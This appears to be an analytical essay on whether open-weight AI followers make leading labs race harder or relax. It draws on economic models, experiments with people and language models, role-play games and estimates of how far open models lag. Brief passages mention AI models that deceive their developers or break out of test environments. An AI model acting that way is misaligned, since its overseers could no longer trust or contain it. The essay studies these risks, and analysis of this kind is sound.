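The model has no drafting, but it is easy to add. Let *v* be the follower's speed while the leader paces. By slowing down, the leader still gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, but it now saves *β*(1 − *v*) because the follower slows too and takes less of its profit. Slowing down then pays if the hazard is above

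(1 − *g*)*α* − *β*(1 − *v*).

If the follower stays at full speed, *v* is 1 and the cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*, as before. If it can't progress without something to copy, it can go no faster than the leader, so *v* equals *g* and the cutoff drops to (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the same as for mutual pacing.

In the paper's example, where the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader would gain by slowing down if this made the follower more than 10% slower. If the follower drops to three quarters of full speed, the leader's cutoff is 0.75 when *β* is 1 and 0.625 when *β* is 1.5. A cheap open substitute therefore makes the leader more willing to slow down only if its maker relies on the leader's work. The extension assumes that the follower returns to full speed as soon as the leader does, and how much real followers slow down would have to be measured.

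Two other simplifications matter for open weights. First, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so a published model behind the frontier adds no danger, although in reality its users could do harm with it. Second, there are only two firms. In a larger group, the threat to race would have to deter every lab.

### Short races and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with income along the way and a large prize at the end. In each round, two developers share an income in proportion to their speed. A careful developer pays for precautions every round. A careless one skips them and works *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers tend to imitate whichever approach has been more successful, and the paper examines which one spreads.

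In the main example, the prize is 10,000, the income is 4 a round and precautions cost 1 a round. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round and the income hardly matters. Over a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so income makes up nearly all of the payoff.

In the short race, two careless developers finish *s* times sooner than two careful ones, so all developers would be better off being careful if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless developer takes the whole prize when it meets a careful one, so careful behaviour spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Values of *p* between them form a dilemma zone, in which carelessness spreads even though everyone would gain from being careful.

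Careful developers do much better in the long race than in the short one. With a 60% chance of disaster, for example, carelessness takes over in the short race and careful behaviour in the long one. If the danger is small and careless developers are often caught, developers may instead take more precautions than is best for them as a group. Han and colleagues report that these results hold when a disaster also harms the other developers.

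If open copying makes the final prize harder to keep, developers' situation becomes less like the short race and more like the long one. This supports the prediction that copying weakens the leading lab's incentive to cut safety corners, if the copy arrives soon enough.

Retaliation is a better deterrent when competition continues than when a race ends quickly. Han and colleagues include developers that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy works in many repeated games, but *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that it doesn't make a short race safer, because the careless developer wins the prize before retaliation can hurt it much. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can deter each other because neither ever wins for good.

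The later paper considers stronger measures, such as careful developers sharing knowledge or staff with one another and refusing to work with careless ones. A careful lab that publishes its model's weights gives similar help to all developers, including careless ones.

Han and colleagues assume that any developer may compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers in networks where a few have many competitors and most have only a few. Carelessness is much less common in these networks, in both short and long races, and influencing a few well-connected developers can change how the rest behave. An industry in which dozens of small labs build on one large open lab's models looks a little like such a network, although building on a lab's models isn't the same as competing with that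 lab.

### When the follower can choose whether to publish

In the models so far, the open copy appears without any lab choosing to publish it. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models that choice in a race where each lab wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible, or as little behind. A lab that publishes gains from outsiders' improvements and a better reputation, but its rivals also learn from what it releases. It publishes if its own gain is larger than its best rival's.

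Suppose the leader is at 10, the runner-up at 8 and a third lab at 5, and any lab that publishes its model gains 1. If the leader's model would raise the runner-up by 2, publishing would cut the leader's lead from 2 to 1, so the leader doesn't publish. If the third lab's model would raise the leader by only 0.2, publishing would cut the third lab's deficit from 5 to 4.2, so the third lab publishes. In general, the labs furthest behind have the most reason to publish, because the leading labs have the least to learn from them.

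Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from the business side. They consider a developer that shares revenue with a company that adapts its model for a specialized use. If the original model is weak, the developer may gain by partly opening it so that the other company will improve it. If the original model is strong, the developer can earn more by charging for access, even when openness would greatly improve the developer's reputation.

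An open follower may therefore stop publishing as it catches up, and according to Anthropic, some may already have done so. Open copies would then reduce the leader's income while the follower was some way behind, but the leader would face an ordinary closed rival once the two were close. The leader therefore can't count on open copying to make the prize less valuable when careless racing would be most dangerous. Neither model includes safety, so neither shows how a leader would respond.

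### A lead that needs constant renewal

The prediction that fast followers relax the race assumes that a leader can respond to smaller rewards by doing less, but a lab with bills to pay may not have that choice. A commenter on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* imagines a lab that would prefer not to push capabilities as fast as possible. It could live off its current model if it had no open competitor, but with an open model close behind, it has to push ahead or lose its customers and go bankrupt. Another comment argues that if an open model as good as GPT-4 is on its way, OpenAI will want to release something like GPT-4.5 before its customers can switch.

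In the earlier example, suppose the coming open model is worth $12 a day. Without the upgrade, the leader's income falls to nothing when the open model arrives. With the upgrade, the leader can still charge $2. If it needs $1.50 a day from each customer to pay its debts, it survives only with the upgrade, so its managers value the upgrade at much more than the extra revenue.

The post's author replied that a lab that only maximises revenue has no such motive, and that the argument requires some kind of threshold in the lab's goals. Bankruptcy is one such threshold. Aghion and colleagues likewise predicted that firms under more pressure from debt may innovate more, and found support for this in British data. But they expected this especially where competition is weak, and a leader with a close open follower is not in that position.

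Even so, a leader that must keep renewing its lead only has to stay far enough ahead that customers will pay for the difference, so it moves about as fast as the follower does. It can do this carefully if the follower advances more slowly than safety research. Otherwise, it has to move faster than its own safety work or lose its customers. This reply is therefore strongest for a lab that depends on selling its latest model, and weaker for a company such as Google, which can pay for AI out of its other businesses.

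In the long run, poor returns might still discourage investors, in line with the relaxing prediction. One commenter thinks this would take quite a while, because founders of successful start-ups tend to believe strongly that they will succeed. Until they changed their minds, the pressure to stay ahead would speed up AI development.

### Falling prices and the safety budget

Open models can be very cheap. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey 2026) cites estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute for one long test of hacking skills. At list prices, the test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though the real cost of running the models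 may differ.

A leader that has to cut its prices has less to spend on everything, including safety. The payoffs of Han and colleagues can illustrate this, although they didn't use them this way. If two developers share an income of 4 a round and precautions cost each of them 1, two careful developers earn 1 each. If open copies reduce the income to 2, two careful developers earn nothing, while two careless ones earn 1 each as long as they avoid disaster. In a long race where nobody catches careless developers, careful behaviour spreads if the chance of disaster is above 64% with an income of 4, or above 79% with an income of 3. With an income of 2, it doesn't spread at any chance of disaster.

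In this model, copying thus encourages care by making the final prize less worth chasing, but discourages it by making precautions harder to afford. The second effect depends on the cost of precautions staying the same as income falls. That is roughly true of testing a new AI model, which costs the same however many people buy it, but less true of checking customers' requests, which costs less when there are fewer requests.

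Lower profits also leave a lab with less to lose. Suppose an upgrade would add $1 a day to a lab's income but carries a 30% chance of a disaster that closes the business. A lab earning $4 a day would turn it down, because a 70% chance of $5 is worth only $3.50, but a lab earning $1 a day would accept it, because a 70% chance of $2 is worth $1.40. This effect does not appear in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where an advance increases profit by the same percentage whatever the firm's current profit. If a lab earns only the difference in value between its own model and a free one, an open follower can remove much of its financial reason to avoid a disaster.

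This doesn't establish the intensifying prediction, because a poorer lab also has less money for training. If it cuts its training and safety budgets by a third each, its models improve more slowly and its smaller safety team has less new danger to deal with. The outcome is worse if managers protect the training budget, which brings in next year's revenue, and take the whole cut from safety. They have less reason to cut safety work that customers will pay for, such as making a model reliable, than work that mainly protects outsiders.

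### Caution that seems futile

A leader might also decide that its precautions make no difference. If somebody will publish a comparable model without safeguards in six months, the leader could give up income and time and only delay the danger.

Part of this reasoning is correct in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The risk depends on the more capable firm, so once a racing rival has passed the leader, the leader can no longer reduce the danger by holding back. But while it is ahead, it alone determines how large the danger is. In the example with payoffs of 0.3396 and 0.3448, slowing down does provide a period of complete safety, but the leader rejects it because the period is short and it would lose the lead.

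Commey models four policies for releasing or withholding an AI system that could help both attackers and defenders: keeping it under the developer's control, giving selected defenders early access before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with hardly any. Withholding the weights delays only people who can't get something comparable elsewhere. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the weights doesn't weaken that state and may deprive ordinary defenders of a useful tool. Withholding is then justified only if it prevents enough misuse by others, or enough irreversible harm, to outweigh what the defenders lose.

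This supports the futility argument only for adversaries with other options. With Commey's illustrative figures, a well-resourced adversary has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, so publication adds relatively little to the capability it could expect to have by then. A casual attacker with no other source gains almost the full capability from publication. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still stop the casual attacker, so they may be worth keeping. If a leader argues that an unsafe copy will exist anyway, it matters who will be able to get and run that copy.

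Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best for society in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, keeping control in 18.3% and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, because he chose the ranges for the assumptions himself and the shares change considerably when he widens or narrows those ranges. But they show that neither withholding nor publishing is always the better policy.

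He also separates what is best for society from what is best for the lab. A lab that earns money from controlled access may withhold more than is best for society, while one trying to undercut a competitor may publish too much. A leading lab may likewise find the futility argument convincing because precautions are expensive.

The argument also fits some dangers better than others. An unsafe copy makes it less useful for the leader to refuse dangerous requests, because the people making them can use the copy instead. Fixing a model that deceives its developers or breaks out of its test environment remains just as useful, because that model is already running on the leader's computers, and a weaker copy elsewhere in six months won't make it safer.

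Drafting weakens the argument further because the leader partly determines when the unsafe copy appears. If the leader holds back for three months, it might delay the copy by two months. Its caution would be completely futile only if the follower could have reached the same level on its own by the same date.

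## Experiments, simulation games and evidence from scientific races

Researchers have studied how people behave in races using paid experiments, role-playing games and the publication records of scientists. All of this evidence is about close competition, but very little of it involves a follower that copies the leader or gives its product away, so most of it bears only indirectly on open-weight models.

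### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. The game is a short version of the repeated race that Han and colleagues had analysed in theory. In each round, both players choose at the same time between a safe move, which takes them forward 1 step, and an unsafe move, which takes them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

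Players earn 1 unit each in a round if both play safe and 2 each if both play unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

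Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. From the second round on, they played unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. A separate test of each person's taste for gambling didn't predict their moves. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups, so the gap between 64% and 56% may not be entirely due to risk.

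The game's payoffs help to explain why the higher risk made so little difference. If both players play safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 units, including half the prize. If one player makes a single unsafe move while the other stays safe, the first wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 units, barring a setback. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe move in nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99 units, far more than the 59 from playing safe. The game is also close to a race for a decisive prize, because nine rounds of income add up to at most about 22 units.

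### Ahead, level and behind

Players responded more to each other than to the risk. Suppose two players are level, both have just played safe, and each has a 50% chance of playing unsafe next. According to the researchers' main statistical model, a player's chance of playing unsafe would rise to about 65% if the rival had just played unsafe instead. If both had just played safe but were one step apart, the chance would be about 43% for the player ahead and 57% for the player behind.

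This matches the intensifying prediction and fits the hope that a leader with more room will be more careful. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The effect of being ahead is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. It also seems to reverse after a player's own unsafe move, when those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to play unsafe again. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the 65% falls to about 57% and could be due to chance.

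Another difficulty is that players were ahead or behind because of their own earlier moves. Unsafe moves are faster, so reckless players tend to end up in front, which could hide some of the caution that a lead produces. To measure the effect of a lead properly, researchers would have to assign leads at random.

Neither player could copy the other or publish anything. They could see each other's moves and progress, but following a rival did not make a player faster, and the winner received 100 units however close the loser was. The experiment is therefore evidence about close races, not about open followers. It also leaves out harm to anyone else. The players bore the whole loss from a setback, which a lab would not, and they still chose the unsafe move more than half the time.

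### The same race played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The share of unsafe moves over the first five rounds was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The human players were in the middle, at 56%.

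The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table shows the share of unsafe moves at each level of maximum risk. The human figures exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Humans | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
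| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, making almost all unsafe moves when the risk was 10% and almost none when it was 90%. This matches a theoretical benchmark, which predicts 99% and 2% unsafe play at those two levels. People were far from both figures.

Pham and colleagues also used two of the models to test races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano's unsafe share was 16% with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's was 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's results support a simple rule that more competitors mean less safety. Adding a company also changes the payoffs and lengthens the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies.

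In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when in last place, similar to the pattern Fernández Domingos and Han report for people. But when the instructions described the company's executive as comfortable with risk, the order reversed, and it played unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal reflects the same problem of reckless players moving to the front. GPT-5.4-nano's position made hardly any difference to how often it played unsafe.

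People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 game fit one of two. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move. The same was true for Claude Sonnet 5, but the gap between the players better predicted GPT-5-nano's moves.

These results may reflect little reasoning about the race. Changing the executive's described attitude from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the result of a move only 22% of the time. That model wasn't one of the seven, so the check doesn't show whether those seven understood the game any better.

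As in the human version of the game, no company could copy another or publish its product. Language models would be a cheap way to try out a new version before paying people to play it. But the result ranged from 17% to 83% depending on the model, so we can't infer from it what a company's managers would do.

### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI in which players can steal and publish. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team decides how to spend its research effort and takes up to two other actions of its own invention, such as poaching researchers or hacking a rival. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*,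 describe 43 games that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, most often with 8 to 12 people.

Companies in these games spent much time telling governments how important safety was, but usually put most of their own research into capability. They either left safety research until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. As they neared the most advanced kind of AI in the game, they hurried to add the safety technologies they had skipped. Facilitators gave almost every team about to deploy such a system an explicit chance to delay it for safety reasons, but no team did.

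This finding is unusually clear, since most of the paper's others describe what happened "often" or "usually". It is also surprising, because more than half of the players in at least ten games worked in AI development or governance, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people are worried about AI. Knowing about the danger evidently wasn't enough to make them wait. However, teams often reached this stage on the last turn, when waiting might have meant never deploying, and the players faced no real consequences from the outcome.

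The games offer some evidence about copying. When all research was public, a race between the companies almost always developed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a published breakthrough that leads several companies to try for the most advanced system at once. Several teams often reached that level on the final turn, and the facilitator then rolled separately to decide whether each system was safe. If each had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 64% with two systems and 51% with three. Public research can therefore add to the danger even if no team becomes more careless.

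Theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events, and it didn't make teams race less either. Victims often found out only near the end, when it was too late to slow down in response. By contrast, a leader can see an open-weight follower coming and plan for it. When teams discovered that a rival was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the runner-up quite often attacked.

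This is the closest any of these studies comes to an open follower, and it seems to count against the relaxing prediction. But the teams published research, not finished models that customers could use instead of the leader's, so the paper doesn't show what happens when a follower takes away the leader's income. The teams were also trying to win by reaching a decisive technology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't compare safety spending between games with public research and games with secret research, so we can't tell whether companies would have raced just as hard if everything had been secret.

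The designers also set the game up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they had progress move faster than they expected it to in reality. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. The games are useful for seeing how a race might go wrong, but not for estimating how often it would.

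### Rushed work in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and whoever publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. Unlike the players in the experiments, they are professionals whose careers depend on the result. According to a review on the law site Jotwell, journals and funders generally require them to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a worldwide repository. The repository includes objective measures of each structure's quality, so researchers can check whether competition makes the work worse.

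Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), model a scientist deciding how long to keep working on a project. More time improves the result but gives a rival more time to publish first. They expect the projects with the most scientific potential to attract the most competitors, and so to be the most rushed. In their data, structures that looked more promising in advance did attract more competition, and they took less time and were of lower quality.

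Scientists tended to finish promising structures faster and to a lower standard, but Stein's doctoral thesis (2021) reports that this tendency was weaker among those whose jobs make being first less important. This makes it less likely that promising structures are lower in quality simply because they are harder to solve. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the kind of job should have made little difference.

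The comparison gives the relaxing prediction some support, because people rushed less if they had less to gain from being first. But it doesn't show that a small prize is enough to stop the rushing. *Scooped!* (Hill and Stein, 2025) finds that teams beaten to publication receive 21% fewer citations and are less likely to appear in a top journal. In an earlier version, Hill and Stein (2023) report that losing makes a team only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Second place therefore gets almost four fifths as many citations as first, yet competition still lowers quality.

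If scientists cared only about citations, a 21% loss would correspond to an enmity of about 0.21 in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. A leader 0.1 ahead of the runner-up would then have a safety level of 0.48, compared with 0.2 at an enmity of 0.5. Scientists also care about jobs, prizes and pride, so their real loss from coming second may be larger than 21%.

A promising protein attracts more rivals because solving it is worth more, so competition and reward rise together. An open-weight follower, by contrast, brings the competition closer while making the lead worth less. *Race to the Bottom* shows that competition and reward rising together lead to hurried work, but it can't show whether closer competition or a smaller reward would have the stronger effect with an open-weight follower.

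Structural biology is another close race without an open follower, although its results are published. Anyone can use a structure once it is public, but by then the winner has secured the credit, and other people's use of the structure tends to bring the winner more citations. In contrast, a leading AI lab loses customers when a follower gives away a copy of its model. And a rival biologist can't download a half-finished structure and catch up before the winner publishes.

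### An experiment with an open follower

A direct test would have to vary the length of the lead and its value separately. The game that Fernández Domingos and Han used could be adapted for this. One person would play the leader, with a randomly assigned starting lead. A computer would play the follower and advance 1.25 steps every round, and the researchers would tell the leader this. The leader would still choose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, so the lead would shrink by a quarter of a step with each safe move and grow by the same amount with each unsafe one.

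The leader would earn income each round instead of a final prize, and this income would be lower if the follower gave its product away.

| Follower | Starting lead | Leader's income per round while ahead | Income per round once behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and closed | 2 steps | 10 | 2 |
| Close and closed | 0.5 steps | 10 | 2 |
| Close and open | 0.5 steps | 4 | 2 |

The leader could play safe for eight rounds, nearly the length of an average race, before a distant follower caught up, but for only two rounds before a close one did. Losing first place would leave the leader 8 units a round worse off if the follower was closed and 2 units worse off if it was open.

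If leaders played unsafe more often against the closed-weight follower that was close behind than against the distant one, the shorter lead would be making them race. If they played unsafe less often against the close open-weight follower than against the close closed-weight one, the smaller reward would be making them race less. Comparing the distant closed-weight follower with the close open-weight one matters most for the debate because it shows which effect is larger.

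A fourth group could face an open follower that depends on the leader's work. The follower would advance 1.25 steps after an unsafe move by the leader but only 1.1 after a safe one. A half-step lead would then last for about five safe rounds instead of two, and leaders who understood this should be more willing to play safe. In another version, leaders would have to pay 3 units a round to stay in business, which they could afford while ahead of an open follower but not once behind. This would test the argument that a lab that must cover its costs can't relax.

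The chance of a setback would rise with the share of unsafe moves, as before, but a setback should also cancel a donation to charity. Leaders would then risk harming other people as well as losing their own money. The researchers could also replace the income with a single prize paid before any copy arrives. If the relaxing effect depends on copies taking away income, it should disappear in that version.

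The experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers would need roughly 145 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the 10% group and the others in the original study. With four groups, that makes 580 people, and paying them at the original rates of up to £7 each would cost about £4,000. A later round could have people play the follower, since the original players seem to have reacted to what their rival had just done, and some may care less about losing to a computer.

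The result would depend on the numbers in the table. A leader whose income falls from 10 to 4 might relax, while one whose income falls from 10 to 8 might race harder. The researchers should therefore try several values, based on how far real open models trail the leader and how much of its income they take.

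## How far open followers trail, and whether they slow when the leader slows

To work out its safety margin, a leading lab needs to know how far behind its rivals are and whether they would slow down if it did. Researchers regularly measure the gap, though their estimates differ by several months. They know much less about how followers would respond to a slower leader.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, between January and May 2026. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months, or about 7 points.

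The four-month estimate may be too low. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). That puts Kimi five to eight months behind, depending on when the closed labs passed its level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that estimates of the lag are noisy because progress is visible only when a lab launches a model.

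The estimated gap differs on other tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a rival index from Artificial Analysis and finds that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One possible reason is that labs can tune their models to tests they have seen. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly hosted model does worse than it should.

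In hacking, where a published model could do a lot of harm, the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October 2026. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint American and British government assessment placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking, although Moonshot claimed the model was comparable to the best American ones.

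Estimates for Chinese models cover a different group from estimates for open-weight models, because Alibaba offers some Qwen models only through its own servers, and OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some weaker models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. In April 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, was also the best Chinese one, so the difference between this average and the four-month estimate for open-weight models mostly reflects the periods covered. If Chinese labs keep their best models closed, open-weight models could fall further behind even if Chinese models overall do not.

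The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, used a lag of about eight months for both groups in August 2026. In PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?*, the China specialist Matt Sheehan said in January that a Chinese company would need 6 to 18 months to match a new leading American model. His range is wider partly because he was predicting how long catching up would take, while most of the other figures describe past lags. Estimates based on public releases may understate the leader's lead, because American labs often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this.

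### Which rival is closest

In the spring of 2026, several closed rivals were closer to the leader than any open follower was. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which took first place on Epoch's index with a score of 159.4. For each rival, the table shows how long before that date OpenAI already had a model better than the rival's best.

| Company | Best model | Score | OpenAI model that already scored higher | Weeks earlier |
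|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 11 |
| Moonshot (open weights) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | GPT-5.2 | 19 |

First place in Epoch's scores also passed between OpenAI and Google four times from mid-November 2025 to early March 2026. Google held it for only 23 days the first time and 14 days the second.

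Some of those changes may be noise. Epoch's margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 155.8 to 167.5, which includes the scores of Google's and Anthropic's best models, so it is hard to be sure which closed lab was ahead. Kimi's score is well below all of theirs. The order was similar in late November, when *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Anthropic's best model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between.

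If every open-weight model had disappeared in April, OpenAI would still have had closed rivals seven weeks behind it. The four-month repair described in the first section would have fit within OpenAI's 19-week lead over Kimi, but not within seven weeks. So removing open followers would have added almost nothing to the time one leading lab could spend on safety without being overtaken.

If the American companies slowed down together, Moonshot's 19-week lag would limit how long they could delay, and that limit would shrink directly as Moonshot got closer. Open followers can also take customers from the leader however far behind they are.

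### What followers gain from the leader

A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding close behind another, where there is less wind. One way they do this is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American labs now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model experiments until it reaches a goal such as solving a maths problem. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, followers can avoid much of this computation by distilling American models. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a maths test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

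CNAS (2026) explains that a follower can target particular skills this way by choosing which questions to ask. Programming seems to be a common target, since about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax that focused on it.

Followers also benefit from leaders' work without querying their models. They can adopt efficiency improvements that American labs have already shown to work, or wait a few months to buy training data and practice environments at lower prices. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although its developers had published limited information.

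ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. This suggests that distillation makes a real difference, although a company falling behind for other reasons might also give this explanation.

### IFP's estimate and its assumptions

IFP estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 months of their lag through distillation. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. If capability rises with computing power as it has in the past, the American labs should be about 13 months ahead. IFP based its estimate of the gain from distillation on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1. 80,000 Hours likens that gain to giving the Chinese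 labs four times as many chips.

These figures fit a formula in which the lead in months is 3.25 × log₂(*R*), where *R* is the ratio of the leader's computing power to the followers'. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds 3.25 months. Quadrupling the followers' chips removes two doublings and cuts the lead by 6.5 months.

Analysts count computing power differently, so the rule can be used to check how much the result depends on the ratio of 16. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* used a ratio of five and expected a lead of three to six months. Parrack put the ratio at about nine between the two countries and 3.5 between one leading lab and another. The last column assumes an actual lag of 6.5 months.

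| Ratio of computing power | Lead it implies | Months left for drafting to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 | 5.9 | None |

It isn't obvious which ratio to use. A country's total compute affects how many experiments its labs can run and how many customers they can serve. But ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that a chip shortage limits individual training runs less than the industry as a whole, because a lab can put much of its compute into one strong model. That favours one of the lower ratios and suggests a smaller role for drafting.

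Drafting probably does help followers, though, because DeepSeek's experiments and ByteDance's experience support it independently of the ratio. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's result. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, other estimates are roughly similar but vary a good deal, and all the forms of drafting together are probably worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

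### The cost of releasing six months late

ChinaTalk's analysis uses IFP's estimate to argue that a leader that delayed its releases would lose less ground than one might think. Suppose followers can get to 6.5 months behind the leader's latest public model by copying, and would be 13 months behind its best internal model on their own. The leader develops models at its usual speed but delays each release by *D* months.

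Followers that copy are then delayed by *D* months too, so the leader's lead in public models stays at 6.5 months. Once the released models are so old that followers do better on their own, each further month of delay shortens the lead by a month. The lead is therefore the smaller of 6.5 and 13 − *D* months. For comparison, the last column gives the lead over followers that don't copy and are 6.5 months behind.

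| Extra delay before release | Lead over followers that copy | Lead over followers that don't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 6.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 9 months | 4 months | 2.5 months behind |
| 12 months | 1 month | 5.5 months behind |

Open followers copy some of the leader's advances and develop others themselves, so a delay by the leader would only partly slow them. If a six-month delay set them back by three months, the leader would lose three months of its public lead.

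The table shows the lead after the delay has fully affected followers. At first, followers would keep learning from models already public while the leader released nothing new, so the leader's public lead could shrink almost to nothing before recovering. A lab that depends on selling the latest model might not survive until its lead recovered.

The leading labs would also have to wait together. If only Anthropic held its models back, followers could copy OpenAI's and Google's instead, and Anthropic would fall behind both American rivals. So the result is more useful to a government considering a rule for all American labs than to one lab deciding whether to be careful.

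### Slowing development instead

A lab that delays a release keeps improving its models in-house, so it is not pacing. After a six-month delay, the leader's best internal model would be about 12.5 months ahead of followers that copy. The delay would give outside testers more time to find faults before the public could use a model, but it would not protect against a model that misbehaves inside the lab.

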